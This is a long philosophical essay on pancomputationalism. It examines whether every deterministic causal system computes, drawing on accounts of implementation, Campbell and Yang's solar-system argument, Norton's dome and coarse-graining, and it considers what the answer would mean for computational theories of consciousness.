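# Is Every Deterministic Causal System a Computer, and What Would That Mean for Consciousness?

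## What it means for a physical system to compute

Pancomputationalism is the view that every physical system performs computations, so that rocks, hurricanes and planetary systems compute just as laptops and calculators do. One argument for this view is based on determinism. If the laws of nature and a system's present state fix what the system does next, it seems to work through its history much as a computer works through a program. This matters to the philosophy of mind because many philosophers and computer scientists think the right computation is enough to produce consciousness. Anyone who agrees with them and also grants that everything computes must either explain why rocks and storms are not conscious or accept that they are.

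A laptop and a planetary system both pass lawfully from state to state, the laptop from one pattern of voltages to the next and the planets from one arrangement to the next. Yet people ordinarily call only the laptop a computer. *When Do Physical Systems Compute?* (2022), a notebook entry on the statistician Cosma Shalizi's website, favours a very liberal use of the word "computation" for physical processes, but grants that it sounds odd to say that the planets are computing their orbits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010) says that a customer who paid for a computer and received an ordinary rock should probably get the money back, but that it is surprisingly hard to say what the rock lacks.

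### States, laws and causal networks

The *state* of a system at a given moment is everything about it that affects what it will do next, and a *state variable* is one of the quantities that make up the state. A frictionless pendulum has two state variables, its angle and its velocity. Wolpert and Korbel (2025), in *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, define a dynamic system by a set of states, a set of times, and a rule that takes any state at one time to a single state at a later time. The rule must give the same result whether it is applied in one step or several. For example, running the pendulum from noon to one o'clock and then from one to two must bring it to the same state as running it from noon to two.

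*Determinism* is the thesis that the laws and the complete state at one time fix the state at every later time. If it is true, two pendulums that start in exactly the same state and surroundings will never diverge.

A system whose parts act on one another can be described as a *causal network*, a set of variables in which each variable's next value depends on the present values of certain others. Take a row of lamps in which each lamp will be on at the next tick if exactly one of its two neighbours is on now. The row is a causal network, and also a simple cellular automaton, which is a grid of cells that all update by the same local rule. The physicist Stephen Wolfram argued that one such rule, "Rule 110", could carry out any computation on an endless row of cells, and Matthew Cook later proved it. But someone still has to choose which patterns of cells count as the input of a computation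 and which as the output, because, as Wolpert and Korbel point out, nothing in a cellular automaton settles this in advance.

### Abstract machines

Computation is first a mathematical notion. *Computational Implementation* (2016) stresses that the models computer scientists use to define computations are abstract entities with no location in space or time and no causes or effects.

The simplest such model is the *finite-state automaton*, an abstract machine with finitely many states and a table giving the next state for each state and input. A turnstile, for example, has two states, locked and unlocked, and two inputs, a coin and a push, so its table has four lines. A coin unlocks a locked turnstile and leaves an unlocked one unlocked, while a push locks an unlocked turnstile and leaves a locked one locked. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*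 (2012), adds a richer model for systems with many parts, which he calls the combinatorial-state automaton. Its state is a list of values instead of a single label, and each entry has its own rule for how it changes depending on the whole list. This model is the abstract counterpart of a causal network, and Chalmers requires any physical system that implements it to have a separate part for each entry.

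A *Turing machine*, which Alan Turing described in 1936, reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a finite list of instructions. For example, a machine that adds one to a tally moves right past the strokes until it reaches a blank square, writes a stroke there and stops. Turing also showed that some of these machines can imitate any other when given a coded description of it. A *universal computer*, such as a laptop, is a machine that can run any program, given enough time and memory. Even a universal computer cannot compute every function of whole numbers, because there are too many functions to list, even in an infinite list that could hold every Turing machine, so most functions have no machine that computes them. A pocket calculator computes but is not universal. Pancomputationalists claim that the solar system performs some computation, as the calculator does, not that it could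 run any program.

### The square of states

*Implementation* is the relation between a physical system and the abstract computation it performs. Philosophers usually explain it with a square:

```
computation:       s1  ───▶  s2
                   ┊         ┊
physical system:   p1  ───▶  p2
```

The top arrow shows the abstract machine going from state s1 to state s2, as specified in its table. The bottom arrow shows the physical system going from p1 to p2 according to the laws of physics. The dotted lines are harder to explain than either arrow. They stand for a *mapping*, a rule that assigns physical states to the states of an abstract computation. The physical system implements the computation only if the two rows match under that rule.

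In *When does a physical system compute?*, Horsman, Stepney and colleagues (2013) describe a machine that adds the binary numbers 01 and 10. Its designers chose a high voltage to stand for 1 and a low voltage to stand for 0. The user sets the voltages in two parts of the hardware to represent 01 and 10, the circuits change the voltages, and the user reads the result as 11 by the same convention. Doing the sum on paper, which corresponds to the top of the square, also gives 11.

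A real voltage can take endlessly many exact values, while the abstract machine has only two digits to match them with. The mapping therefore needs *coarse-graining*, which means grouping many exact physical states into one state of a simpler description, for instance by treating every voltage above some threshold as high. Wolpert and Korbel give the resulting condition a precise form. Leaving out the times, it reads

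f(φ(y)) ⊆ φ(g(y)).

Here y is a state of the computation, φ(y) is the group of physical states that stand for y, g is the computational step, and f takes each physical state to the one it evolves into over the same interval. If the system starts in any physical state that stands for y, it will evolve into one that stands for the next computational state, g(y).

### A rock that reads 0101

Philosophers disagree about what conditions a mapping from physical states to computational states must meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the main positions with a rock that warms in the morning sun from temperature T to T+1, then to T+2 and T+3. The rock can be compared to a NOT gate, a circuit element that returns 1 when it receives 0 and returns 0 when it receives 1. If the gate's output feeds back into its input, the gate alternates between the two digits. If T and T+2 are mapped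 onto 0, and T+1 and T+3 onto 1, the warming rock goes through the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, and each of the three steps agrees with the NOT gate's table.

According to the *simple mapping account*, which derives from Hilary Putnam's work in the 1960s, the rock has therefore implemented a NOT gate. The account requires a mapping from physical states to computational states, and physical transitions that mirror the computational ones. The rock meets both conditions, and it would also meet them for other machines. If each of the four temperatures has its own label, A, B, C and D, the rock becomes a counter that steps through four states.

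Defenders of a *counterfactual account* reject the rock because it fails the counterfactual condition, which requires that a system would also have made the right transitions from states and inputs that did not occur. A rock at temperature T in the evening is in a state that stands for 0, but it cools down and does not go on to a state that stands for 1. Wolpert and Korbel's formula excludes the rock for the same reason, since it covers every physical state in the group and not just those on the morning's record. Chalmers's *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) explains the difference using two kinds of "if". The weak kind means only that state q followed when the system was in state p. The strong kind means that if the system were in p, however it got there, it would go on to q. Chalmers compares the strong kind to a law of nature. If masses attracted each other only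 between 12:00 and 12:07 today, because of unusual conditions, nobody would call that a law.

The condition also covers the parts of a machine's table that a particular run never uses. Suppose every visitor one morning pays before pushing the turnstile. A turnstile with a broken lock, which would let anyone through, produces the same record as a working one. On the simple mapping account, this record is enough for both to implement the automaton described above. On the counterfactual account, only the working one does, because it would have stayed locked if someone had pushed without paying.

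On a *causal account*, the earlier physical state has to cause the later one. The rock fails this test too, since the sun makes it reach T+1, not its being at T. Both accounts rule out the rock, but they can give different results in other cases. If a lamp that never went out warmed a rock by one degree a minute, whatever the rock's temperature, the step from T to T+1 would be dependable enough for the counterfactual account. The rock would still fail the causal account, because the lamp would be doing the heating. Chalmers requires both dependability and causation. He says that being in one state must *reliably cause* the system to enter the next, and the encyclopedia lists him under both accounts.

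The rock may still perform some computation. The objection about the evening holds only if the sun is left out of the system. If the state includes the sun's position, the rock and sun together are in different states in the morning and the evening, so they can behave differently. A system that fails to implement one automaton may also implement a simpler one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that on all of these accounts every physical system satisfies at least some computational description. Philosophers who find this too permissive have proposed stricter accounts, on which a system must have the right function, or must process representations, to compute.

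### Describing, simulating and computing

Much of the appeal of pancomputationalism comes from conflating three claims about a system: that mathematics can describe it, that a computer can simulate it, and that it computes.

Newton's equations count as a good description of the solar system because their predictions match what astronomers observe. Horsman and colleagues show that this kind of successful prediction has the same square structure as computation. A physicist represents a physical state mathematically, calculates the later state, and compares the result with a representation of what actually happened. The two need only agree within some margin of error. A square whose corners match therefore cannot by itself distinguish a computer from a planet that physicists understand well. Horsman and colleagues distinguish them by where the process starts. A physicist starts with a physical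 thing and uses mathematics to predict it, while a computer user starts with an abstract problem and uses a physical thing to get the answer. Not every philosopher will accept that computing requires something that encodes and decodes, but the similarity between prediction and computation holds even if this proposal is rejected.

A *simulation* is a computation whose states represent the successive states of another system. A laptop that calculates the positions of the planets day by day simulates the solar system. The laptop is computing, but that doesn't settle whether the planets are. Horsman and colleagues add that, strictly speaking, the laptop simulates a *model* of the planets, and that the two physical systems are related only through their abstract descriptions. A simulator doesn't have to be digital. Engineers have used wind tunnels to simulate flight, and a pendulum can simulate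 a spring.

Müller (2014), in *Pancomputationalism*, applies a similar distinction to a ball that bounces until it comes to rest. The remark that "this is all computation" could mean that it is useful to describe the ball's future states as computed from its present state. It could also mean that such a computation explains the future states, which Müller equates with saying that a deterministic physics is true and that mathematics can express it. Or it could mean that the ball's future is literally computed, and that bouncing is nothing but computation. A deterministic theory of the ball supports the claim about explanation, but the claim that the ball computes needs further argument.

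Müller objects to the strongest reading, on which physical processes are nothing but computations. If that were true, reproducing the computation would reproduce the process, and a computer model of a hurricane would be a hurricane. This is a good argument against reducing physics to computation, but it does not count against the weaker claim that a hurricane is a mass of moving air that also implements some computation.

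### Limited and unlimited pancomputationalism

*Limited pancomputationalism* is the view that every physical system performs at least one computation, fixed by objective facts about the system. Chalmers readily accepts it. Every system implements the automaton that has a single state and stays in it, he notes, and most implement one that alternates between two states. He denies that this makes the notion of computation empty, because far fewer systems perform complicated computations. An automaton whose state is a list of 1,000 entries, each with ten possible values, has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states. To implement it, a physical system has to make the right transition from every one of them. Chalmers puts the chance that an arbitrary set of physical states would do so at less than one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ raised to the power 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

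*Unlimited pancomputationalism* is the view that every sufficiently complex physical system performs every computation, or very many unrelated ones. It usually depends on placing few restrictions on how physical states are mapped to computational ones. Putnam offered a proof of one version in 1988, and John Searle argued for another on the ground that computation is *observer-relative*, meaning that a system computes only because of how someone interprets or uses it. Chalmers's enormous number does not by itself refute these arguments, because it applies to states picked without regard to the computation, and the case for the unlimited view depends on being free to pick the states afterwards.

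The dispute is more than technical because of *computational functionalism*, the view that performing the right computation is sufficient for consciousness, whatever the system is made of. Consciousness here means *phenomenal consciousness*, or subjective experience. A system has it if there is something it is like to be that system. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) warns against confusing computational functionalism with functionalism in general, which ties mental states to how a system is organised but doesn't require that organisation to be computational.

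If computational functionalism and unlimited pancomputationalism are both true, a rock performs whatever computation makes a person conscious, and so the rock is conscious. Chalmers saw that if Putnam's result holds, we must either accept an extreme panpsychism, on which minds are everywhere, or give up the idea that computation suffices for a mind. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) uses the same argument against machine consciousness and extends it to clouds, rivers and the economy. In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, Ma and Kanai (2026) concede that the argument succeeds against any functionalist who lets an interpreter freely choose how physical states map to computational ones, since consciousness would then depend on an outsider's labels, but they deny that implementation has to depend on such a choice. Engineers decide whether to call a high voltage "1", but once the circuit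 is built, their label has no effect on whether that voltage switches the next transistor.

Limited pancomputationalism has milder consequences. It counts a planetary system as computing, but it doesn't imply that the system performs the kind of computation that matters for a mind. Chalmers argues that a stomach implements some computation but that his workstation could implement the same one without digesting anything, so the computation is not what makes the process digestion. Computational functionalists say that minds are different, because a system has a mind *in virtue of* the computation it performs. They therefore have to explain which computations give a system a mind, since knowing only that a system computes isn't enough to determine whether it is conscious.

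They also face a difficulty with the counterfactual condition, which kept the rock from being a NOT gate. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), following the philosopher Colin Klein, points out that what a system computes depends on what could have happened, whereas its experience presumably depends only on what does happen. The two turnstiles computed different things because they would have responded differently to a push that nobody made. By the same reasoning, two brains could go through the same activity for an hour, and one might be conscious and the other not, because of how they would have responded to something that never happened.

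## The argument from determinism to computation

The counterfactual condition stops the warming rock from counting as a NOT gate, but it lets in a great many other systems. If laws settle what a system would do from every state it could be in, the system meets the condition for whatever function those laws describe. The argument that every deterministic system computes rests on this point. It runs as follows:

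1. At each moment the system is in some state.
2. Numbers can record that state.
3. A law fixes the next numbers from the present ones.
4. A system computes a function if it would follow that function from every starting state.
5. Therefore every deterministic causal system computes at least one function, namely the one that its own law describes.

The argument is valid. If the first three premises are true, some function takes each list of numbers to the next one. The system would follow that function from any starting state, because a law also covers states that never occur. By the fourth premise, following the function in this way is computing it.

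The first premise is little more than the definition of a state. The second raises no problem for a row of lamps, but a planet's position may need infinitely many digits, and the law may no longer hold once they are rounded off. The third premise assumes both determinism and that the numbers capture everything that affects what happens next. A pendulum is deterministic, but if an observer records its angle and not its velocity, the same number will sometimes come before a rise and sometimes before a fall. Most of the philosophical dispute is about the fourth premise, which states the counterfactual account of computation.

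### A network with two variables

Take two lamps, A and B, each of which is either on (1) or off (0). At every tick of a clock, A takes the value that B had at the last tick, and B takes the opposite of the value that A had. Both lamps change at once. With A's value written first, the whole law fits into four lines:

| State now (A, B) | A next (B's last value) | B next (opposite of A's last value) | Next state |
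|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 1 | 01 |
| 01 | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| 11 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 00 |

If the lamps start at 00, they go through 01, 11 and 10, return to 00 at the fourth tick, and repeat this cycle for as long as the power lasts.

The table is a finite-state automaton with four internal states. Its only input is the tick of the clock, and its output can be the pattern of lit lamps. Two lamps with the right wiring between them implement this automaton because each state reliably causes the next one in the table, as Chalmers requires.

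A film of the lamps going once round the cycle wouldn't prove that they implement the automaton, even though it would show all four states and so every line of the table. Suppose a second pair of lamps has no wires between them, and a timer lights them in the same order. Someone switches on both lamps in each pair by hand when they would otherwise have shown 00. The wired lamps will then go to 10, as the table requires, but the lamps on the timer will go to 01. Only the wired pair would follow the table from whatever state it was put in.

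It is less clear which function the wired lamps compute. One answer is the function in the table. Another is negation of both digits, because if a user sets the lamps and reads them two ticks later, each shows the opposite of its original setting. After four ticks, the lamps show what the user put in. An observer who notes only whether the two lamps match will see them alternate between "same" and "different", as a two-state automaton would. All of these descriptions are true of the same wiring.

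### The solar system

Few people would object to calling two wired lamps a very small computer. The philosophers Campbell and Yang, in *Does the Solar System Compute the Laws of Motion?* (2021), apply the same reasoning to the planets. They begin with a precise statement of the counterfactual account. Let i be any input state that something outside the system might put it into, let M be a mapping from physical states to abstract ones, and let f be a function. The system computes f if, from any such i, it would reliably evolve into the state

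M⁻¹(f(M(i))).

Read from the inside out, the formula translates the physical state into numbers, applies the function to them, and translates the answer back into a physical state.

For the solar system, the input is the location, velocity and mass of every body in it at some time, and the output is the state of those bodies at a later time. The laws of motion give the function, and the mapping pairs each variable in the equations with the physical property it represents. If someone rearranged the planets, they would still move as the laws require, so they would reach the state that the function gives for the new arrangement. On the counterfactual account, the solar system therefore computes the laws of motion.

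Campbell and Yang argue that it doesn't matter that nobody can set the planets to a chosen input. They imagine a laptop on a planet whose only intelligent inhabitants are ants too weak to press the keys. The laptop would still respond to key presses as any other laptop would. Similarly, people's inability to move planets doesn't change what the planets would do if something moved them.

The reasoning extends to every system with deterministic laws. It doesn't extend to indeterministic systems, because their inputs leave more than one output open.

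### Copeland's demand for an algorithm

The philosopher Jack Copeland tried to block the argument by requiring more for computation than the fourth premise does. His paper *What is computation?* (1996) begins, "To compute is to execute an algorithm." On this account, getting from the right inputs to the right outputs is not enough. The system must get there by following an *algorithm*, a set of instructions, and it must have an *architecture*, the organisation of parts that makes it possible to carry out those instructions. In a Turing machine, the algorithm is the table of instructions, and the architecture includes the tape and the head that reads and writes on it.

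Copeland considers an algorithm for the laws of motion that requires shifting the bits in a register (a row of storage cells) one place to the right. Campbell and Yang report that he expects readers to find it ludicrous that the solar system consists of binary registers. He therefore challenges anyone who thinks the solar system computes to describe its architecture and algorithm.

His full definition has three parts. The first is a specification of an architecture and an algorithm. The second is a labelling scheme, his term for the mapping, which picks out parts of the physical system and gives a method for telling which label each part has at any time. If the specification is true of the system under those labels, the system and its labels together form a *model* of the specification. The third is a requirement that the model be *honest*, which means that nobody devised the labels to fit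 what the system had already done and that the labels meet the counterfactual condition.

Copeland added the honesty requirement because of Searle's claim that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar. Someone could label the wall's states by recording a real computer as it runs the program, then matching each entry in the record to whatever state the wall was in at the time. The real computer would then have done all the computing. Scheutz (1998), in *Do Walls Compute After All?*, argues that the two honesty conditions are too weak to exclude every such labelling, but they do exclude this one.

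Campbell and Yang accept Copeland's challenge. They agree that the solar system has no registers and nothing like the head of a Turing machine, so they choose a cellular automaton, an abstract machine with fewer parts to match.

Campbell and Yang first turn positions into bits by laying imaginary rulers along the axes of a map of the solar system. Each ruler consists of positive and negative bars, which stand for 1 and 0, and each new ruler has shorter bars than the last. Three rulers on the x-axis divide it into eight intervals, so they give three bits for Earth's x-position, and three rulers on the y-axis give three more. In their example, Earth's x-position is 110 and its y-position is 000. Additional rulers make the positions more precise, and further sets cover the third dimension and the velocities, masses and rotations of all the bodies.

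Each ruler corresponds to one cell in a loop. In an elementary cellular automaton, a cell's next value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Campbell and Yang instead let each cell's next value depend on every cell in the loop, and they add an *index cell*, which permanently holds an asterisk. A loop has no beginning, so the asterisk gives the rules a fixed reference point. The rules can then treat the cell two places to the right of the asterisk differently from the cell five places to the right.

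Suppose that Earth's reading changes from 110 000 to 011 000 in one time-step. The automaton must then make this transition:

```
* 1 1 0 0 0 0   ───▶   * 0 1 1 0 0 0
```

Six rules are enough, one for each cell other than the index cell. One, for example, changes the third cell after the asterisk from 0 to 1 when the loop is in state *110000. These rules cover only one of the loop's 64 possible states, so the full table needs 384 rules. A table for the whole solar system would be vastly larger, and it would also have to include velocities, since Earth's position alone doesn't determine where it will be next. But the rules for any given transition are easy to write down, so Campbell and Yang conclude that a suitable table exists. They call the resulting machine the Solar System Simulator.

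The simulator has inputs, outputs, an architecture and an algorithm, which is all Copeland requires of an abstract computing device. Campbell and Yang argue that the solar system is an honest model of the simulator. The labels linking the planets to the simulator don't have to be chosen after watching the planets move, since even ancient astronomers predicted eclipses and NASA can work out in advance where Mars will be when a probe arrives. The labels also work for arrangements that never occur. If God moved the planets, measuring their new positions with the same rulers would give the simulator's new starting state, and its later states would continue to match the planets.

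The construction succeeds because Copeland's definition is less demanding than it looks. It allows the simulator's algorithm to be just a list of which state follows which, with no intermediate calculation. It also allows three of the simulator's cells to correspond to one planet's position along one axis, which Chalmers would rule out for his automata with separate parts. If finitely many bits can record a system's states and a law connects those states, a list of transitions can always serve as the algorithm.

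Campbell and Yang consider two replies that Copeland could make. One is that nothing in the solar system corresponds to the index cell. They answer that the index cell never changes, so any permanent feature of the solar system, such as having a centre of gravity, can stand for it.

Copeland might also point out that the simulator, unlike the solar system, is programmable. With different rules, the same loop of cells could have played chess or forecast the weather, but no arrangement of the planets would make them play chess. Campbell and Yang answer that Copeland's definition concerns only the algorithm a machine actually has. If he revised it to include the algorithms the machine might have had, they would redescribe the simulator so that its rules belonged to its architecture. They think this is legitimate because the line between architecture and algorithm is a matter of convention. A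 switch that must stay off is equally fixed whether someone welds it in place, padlocks it and throws away the key, or attaches a "do not touch" notice that everyone obeys. The redescribed machine, which they call "Firmware SSS", can only simulate the solar system, so the solar system can match everything it could do.

This is a good answer to Copeland, but it limits what Campbell and Yang have shown, because nobody can program the machine that the solar system implements.

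### Accepting the conclusion

Campbell and Yang think that philosophers should keep the simple counterfactual account and accept that the solar system computes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Chalmers and Scheutz as other philosophers who accept limited pancomputationalism. Campbell and Yang see no problem with their conclusion, because pocket calculators and phones also compute without having minds. They say that the solar system and the brain both compute, but that they compute different things. They don't say which computations distinguish systems with minds from those without.

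The mathematician and novelist Rudy Rucker holds a popular version of the view. In *Computers Will Be Alive and Intelligent*, his notes for a public debate, Rucker (2005) defines a computation as a deterministic process that obeys a finitely describable rule. He believes that every natural process is a computation, including the weather, the stock market and the human mind. He says that any object is a computer in a broad sense, but for the debate he reserves the word for machines that people have made.

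Under Rucker's definition, a deterministic process is a computation as long as its rule has a finite description. A deterministic process could fail this requirement if its law were an endless list of unrelated transitions. Rucker infers that consciousness is a kind of computation, since it is a physical process and physics consists of deterministic computations. But the same inference would make digestion a kind of computation, and Chalmers's example of the stomach counts against that.

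### Objections and replies

Critics think that a definition of computing that covers puddles and planets must be wrong, because the word "computer" would no longer distinguish phones from rocks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the view seems to do an injustice to computer science, where building a system that computes reliably takes a lot of technical work.

Campbell and Yang respond that philosophers may want either an analysis of the everyday word or the technical notion that a computational theory of mind needs. They concede that the counterfactual account fails as an analysis of the everyday word, but they are interested only in the technical notion. Chalmers offers a way to keep the everyday contrast as well. He says a computer must be programmable, meaning that it can implement many different computations depending on how someone sets it up. On this view the planets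 compute but are not a computer. This also explains why engineers have to work so hard. They want a machine that performs whatever computation someone chooses, while a planet performs only the computations fixed by the law that governs it.

Another objection, which Campbell and Yang attribute to the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini, is that the counterfactual account doesn't distinguish computational explanation from ordinary causal explanation. For example, a meteorologist who says that a storm computes its next state seems to add nothing to the statement that its present state causes the next one. Campbell and Yang see no problem with computational explanation being one kind of causal explanation, and they cite Chalmers's view that computation is a language for describing a system's causal organisation.

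The encyclopedia raises the same concern about theories of the mind. The claim that cognition is computation was supposed to help explain the mind, but it seems to explain much less if every physical process is a computation. Defenders answer that the explanation comes from the *particular* computation. For example, a calculator gives the answers it does because it adds, not merely because it computes. This is a fair answer, but it means that saying only that the brain computes tells us almost nothing about the mind.

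According to the encyclopedia, Anderson and Piccinini (2024) object that limited pancomputationalists are wrong about causal structure. Even in a circuit designed to compute, the mapping has to ignore much of what happens at the microscopic level, so the computation doesn't mirror the circuit's microscopic causal structure. They argue that the match can be no better in an ordinary object. This is a strong objection to the claim that a system's computation is the same thing as its causal structure. It is a weaker objection to Chalmers's definition, which allows many exact physical states to count as one computational state. For example, the two lamps follow their table however the individual electrons in the wires move.

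The last objection is that every moderately complex system fits indefinitely many computational descriptions. A modeller can represent a galaxy as a cellular automaton, with various cell sizes and time-steps, or as a Turing machine. Limited pancomputationalists seem committed to saying that the galaxy performs all these computations at once, and critics doubt that computers or brains compute in that sense.

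One reply is to accept this consequence. Chalmers points out that the machine on his desk runs a text editor, a clock program and many smaller computations at the same time. He grants that no single computation is *the* one a system performs, but insists that whether it performs any given one is an objective question. The lamp example supports him. The lamps negate two digits and also alternate between "same" and "different", but no grouping of their four states will make them count to five. A system may therefore perform an unlimited number of computations even though most computations are excluded.

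Alternatively, a pancomputationalist can look for one privileged description, perhaps the most accurate computational description of the lowest physical level. This works only if physics has a lowest level and is computational there, and the argument from determinism doesn't establish either. It is safer to accept that a system performs many computations, but anyone who accepts this and also thinks that computation explains consciousness has to say which of a brain's many computations matters.

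### Three meanings of "equivalent to a computer"

Someone who accepts the argument might conclude that every deterministic system is "equivalent to a computer". This could mean that the system performs some computation, that a universal computer could simulate it, or that it is itself a universal computer.

The argument supports the claim that the system performs some computation. The lamps do, and if the fourth premise is right, the solar system does too.

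Whether a universal computer could simulate the system depends partly on what "simulate" means. The encyclopedia distinguishes two senses. A universal computer can simulate another digital machine by computing exactly the same function, and it can simulate the weather by describing approximately how the weather will develop. A laptop can simulate the lamps exactly, because their whole law is a table of four lines. The accuracy of a weather simulation depends on how the atmosphere behaves, how much meteorologists know about it, which numerical methods they use, and how much time and memory they have. Rucker claims that a desktop machine with enough memory, enough speed and the right software could emulate any system. He also believes that every natural process obeys a finitely describable deterministic rule. His claim follows from that belief only if a program could carry out every such rule,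 which depends on whether physics is computable.

Being a universal computer is far more demanding, as Rule 110 shows. Each cell's next value depends on its left neighbour, itself and its right neighbour. Three cells can form eight patterns, so a rule of this type is a list of eight answers, and there are 256 possible lists. This is the list for Rule 110:

```
left, self, right:   111  110  101  100  011  010  001  000
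next value:           0    1    1    0    1    1    1    0
```

The answers, read as the binary number 01101110, make 110, which gives the rule its name. From a single 1, the row develops like this:

```
0 0 0 0 0 1 0
0 0 0 0 1 1 0
0 0 0 1 1 1 0
0 0 1 1 0 1 0
0 1 1 1 1 1 0
```

Rule 110 is universal because someone can encode any program and its data in the starting pattern, and applying the rule's eight cases will then run the program. Different starting patterns act as different programs under the same rule.

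A universal computer also needs unlimited memory, but Campbell and Yang describe Rule 110 on a finite loop of cells. A loop of ten cells, for example, has only 1,024 possible patterns, so it must return to an earlier one within 1,024 steps and then repeat the same cycle forever. Strictly speaking, Rule 110 is universal only on an endless row of cells. A laptop also has finite memory, so people call it universal only in a looser sense.

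Determinism doesn't guarantee either of these features. If all eight answers in the list were 0, the row would still be a deterministic causal network and could still be endless. But every cell would hold 0 after one tick, whatever the starting pattern, so no choice of pattern could make the row run a different program. The two lamps aren't universal either, since they have only four states and one fixed cycle. The argument from determinism gives no reason to think that a storm or a planetary system is universal. The machine that Campbell and Yang finally match to the solar system, Firmware SSS, has only one program.

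## Whether classical physics supplies what the argument needs

The argument from determinism requires a law that determines what a system would do from every starting state. Campbell and Yang's answer to Copeland also requires that finitely many bits be enough to apply that law. Newtonian physics nearly always supplies such a law, but finitely many bits are rarely enough to apply it, which is the more serious problem.

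### One state with many futures

The best-known exception to Newtonian determinism comes from a philosopher of physics. Norton (2008), in *The Dome*, describes a point-sized mass at rest on top of a frictionless dome. At a distance r from the top, measured along the surface, the dome has dropped by (2/3g)r^(3/2), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. With this shape, gravity pulls a unit mass outward along the surface with a force of √r, so Newton's second law gives

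d²r/dt² = √r.

One solution is that r stays at 0 and the mass never moves. But for any time T there is another solution:

r(t) = 0 until time T, and r(t) = (t − T)⁴/144 afterwards.

Here the mass sits still until T and then slides off without being pushed. If T is 3, for example, then at time 5 the mass is 16/144, or 1/9, from the top. Its acceleration is (5 − 3)²/12, or 1/3, which is the square root of 1/9, as the equation requires. Since T can be any time and the mass can go in any direction, one initial state has infinitely many possible futures.

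This is consistent with Newton's first law. At time T the mass is still at the top, where there is no force and no acceleration, and at every later moment it is off the top and a force acts on it. Norton explains on his website that T is the last moment of rest and that there is no first moment of motion at which to look for a cause. He also suggests running the motion backwards. Someone could slide the mass up the dome at the right speed to stop at the top, where it could stay for a day or a year. Newton's laws also allow the reverse, in which the mass rests at the top for that long and then slides down. On a hemispherical dome, the mass would take forever to reach the top, so the reversed motion would have no period of rest.

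An equation of this kind provably has only one solution if the force meets the *Lipschitz condition*, which means that the force never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in position. The force √r fails the condition at the top, where its slope is infinite. The philosopher Alexandre Korolev has suggested that Newtonian physics tacitly includes the condition. Norton replies that the condition is sufficient for a unique solution but not necessary, so making it a law might exclude harmless systems. He adds that for most of the theory's history physicists took Newton's three laws to define it. But van Strien (2014), in *The Norton Dome and the Nineteenth Century Foundations of Determinism*, argues that nineteenth-century physicists mostly presupposed determinism and did not derive it from their equations, so a case like the dome need not have changed their minds. Malament, in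 *Norton's Slippery Slope*, says "it depends" whether Newtonian particle mechanics is deterministic.

Other critics object to the idealisations. The mass has no size, the surface is perfectly rigid and smooth, and its curvature is infinite at the top. Norton says that textbooks use similar idealisations, such as a table with a perfectly sharp edge. He grants that quantum mechanics forbids a real mass from being exactly at rest at an exact point, but his claim is about Newton's theory, not the world.

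Chen and Kuo (2026), in *Finite Bodies on Norton's Dome*, replace the point mass with a rigid ball and prove that a ball of any radius, however small, will stay at the top if it starts there at rest. The ball's centre moves along a rounder curve than the dome's surface. If the ball could leave the top, its speed near the top would be about √(g/ρ) times the distance its centre had moved, where ρ is the ball's radius. Each doubling of that distance would take the same time, about 0.07 seconds for a ball with a radius of ten centimetres. Tracing the motion back to the top would take infinitely many doublings, so the ball could never have started. For a point mass, the doublings take less time nearer the top, and their total time is finite. Chen and Kuo don't claim that every body with volume will stay at the top, since one with a sharp tip may not meet their conditions.

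Newton's laws also allow particles to disappear. *Struggles with the Continuum* (Baez 2016) describes a case with five point masses that Zhihong Xia constructed in 1992. Four heavy bodies form two orbiting pairs, and a light fifth body travels back and forth between the pairs. With each trip, the bodies within each pair move closer together, which releases energy, and the pairs move apart faster. The light body makes infinitely many trips in a finite time, by the end of which the pairs are infinitely far away. After that the equations have no solution, so they don't specify a later state. Newton's laws also allow the reverse, in which bodies arrive from infinitely far away. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* calls such a body a "space invader", and no earlier state of the world would have allowed anyone to predict its arrival.

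Such escapes may have probability zero. Quaschner (2026), in *A general improbability result for non-collision singularities*, reports that they are impossible with three bodies and possible with four. Mathematicians have proved that the four-body starting states that lead to an escape have measure zero, meaning that a state picked at random has probability zero of being one of them. Whether this holds in general for more than four bodies is still open. In any case, real planets have a size, which limits how much energy they can release by approaching each other, and under relativity they cannot go faster than light.

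An astronomer can ignore starting states that have no chance of occurring, but the counterfactual condition covers states that never occur. Defenders of the argument can still leave the problematic states out of the mapping. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers often map only a subset of a system's physical states onto computational ones. This seems reasonable, and the planets still follow a law from every state in the mapping.

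### What rounding does to a law

One example is a law that applies to any number from 0 up to but not including 1. At each tick, it doubles the number and drops any whole-number part, so 0.3 becomes 0.6, then 0.2, then 0.4. This law is deterministic, since each number has exactly one successor. In binary, it deletes the first digit after the point and moves the others one place to the left.

Suppose an instrument shows only the first three binary digits, and that it now reads 0.011. The next reading depends on the fourth digit, which the instrument doesn't show:

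```
exact state    reading   ───▶   next exact state    next reading
0.0110...      0.011            0.110...            0.110
0.0111...      0.011            0.111...            0.111
```

Although the exact law is deterministic, its three-digit description is not, so it fails the condition that Wolpert and Korbel set for coarse-graining. The reading 0.011 covers all the numbers from 3/8 up to 1/2. Doubling spreads them over the range from 3/4 up to 1, which contains two readings, so a table cannot list a single next reading for 0.011.

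A better instrument only delays the problem. With a hundred digits, one can predict the three-digit reading for only the next 97 ticks, because each tick uses up a digit. Grouping the numbers differently doesn't help either. If a group contains a range of numbers, however narrow, the range doubles in width at each tick until it covers everything from 0 to 1. A correct table would have to keep the whole range inside one group at every tick, so once the range covers everything, that group must contain every number. The only automaton without inputs that this system implements is therefore the trivial one with a single state, unless the groups are scattered sets that contain no range.

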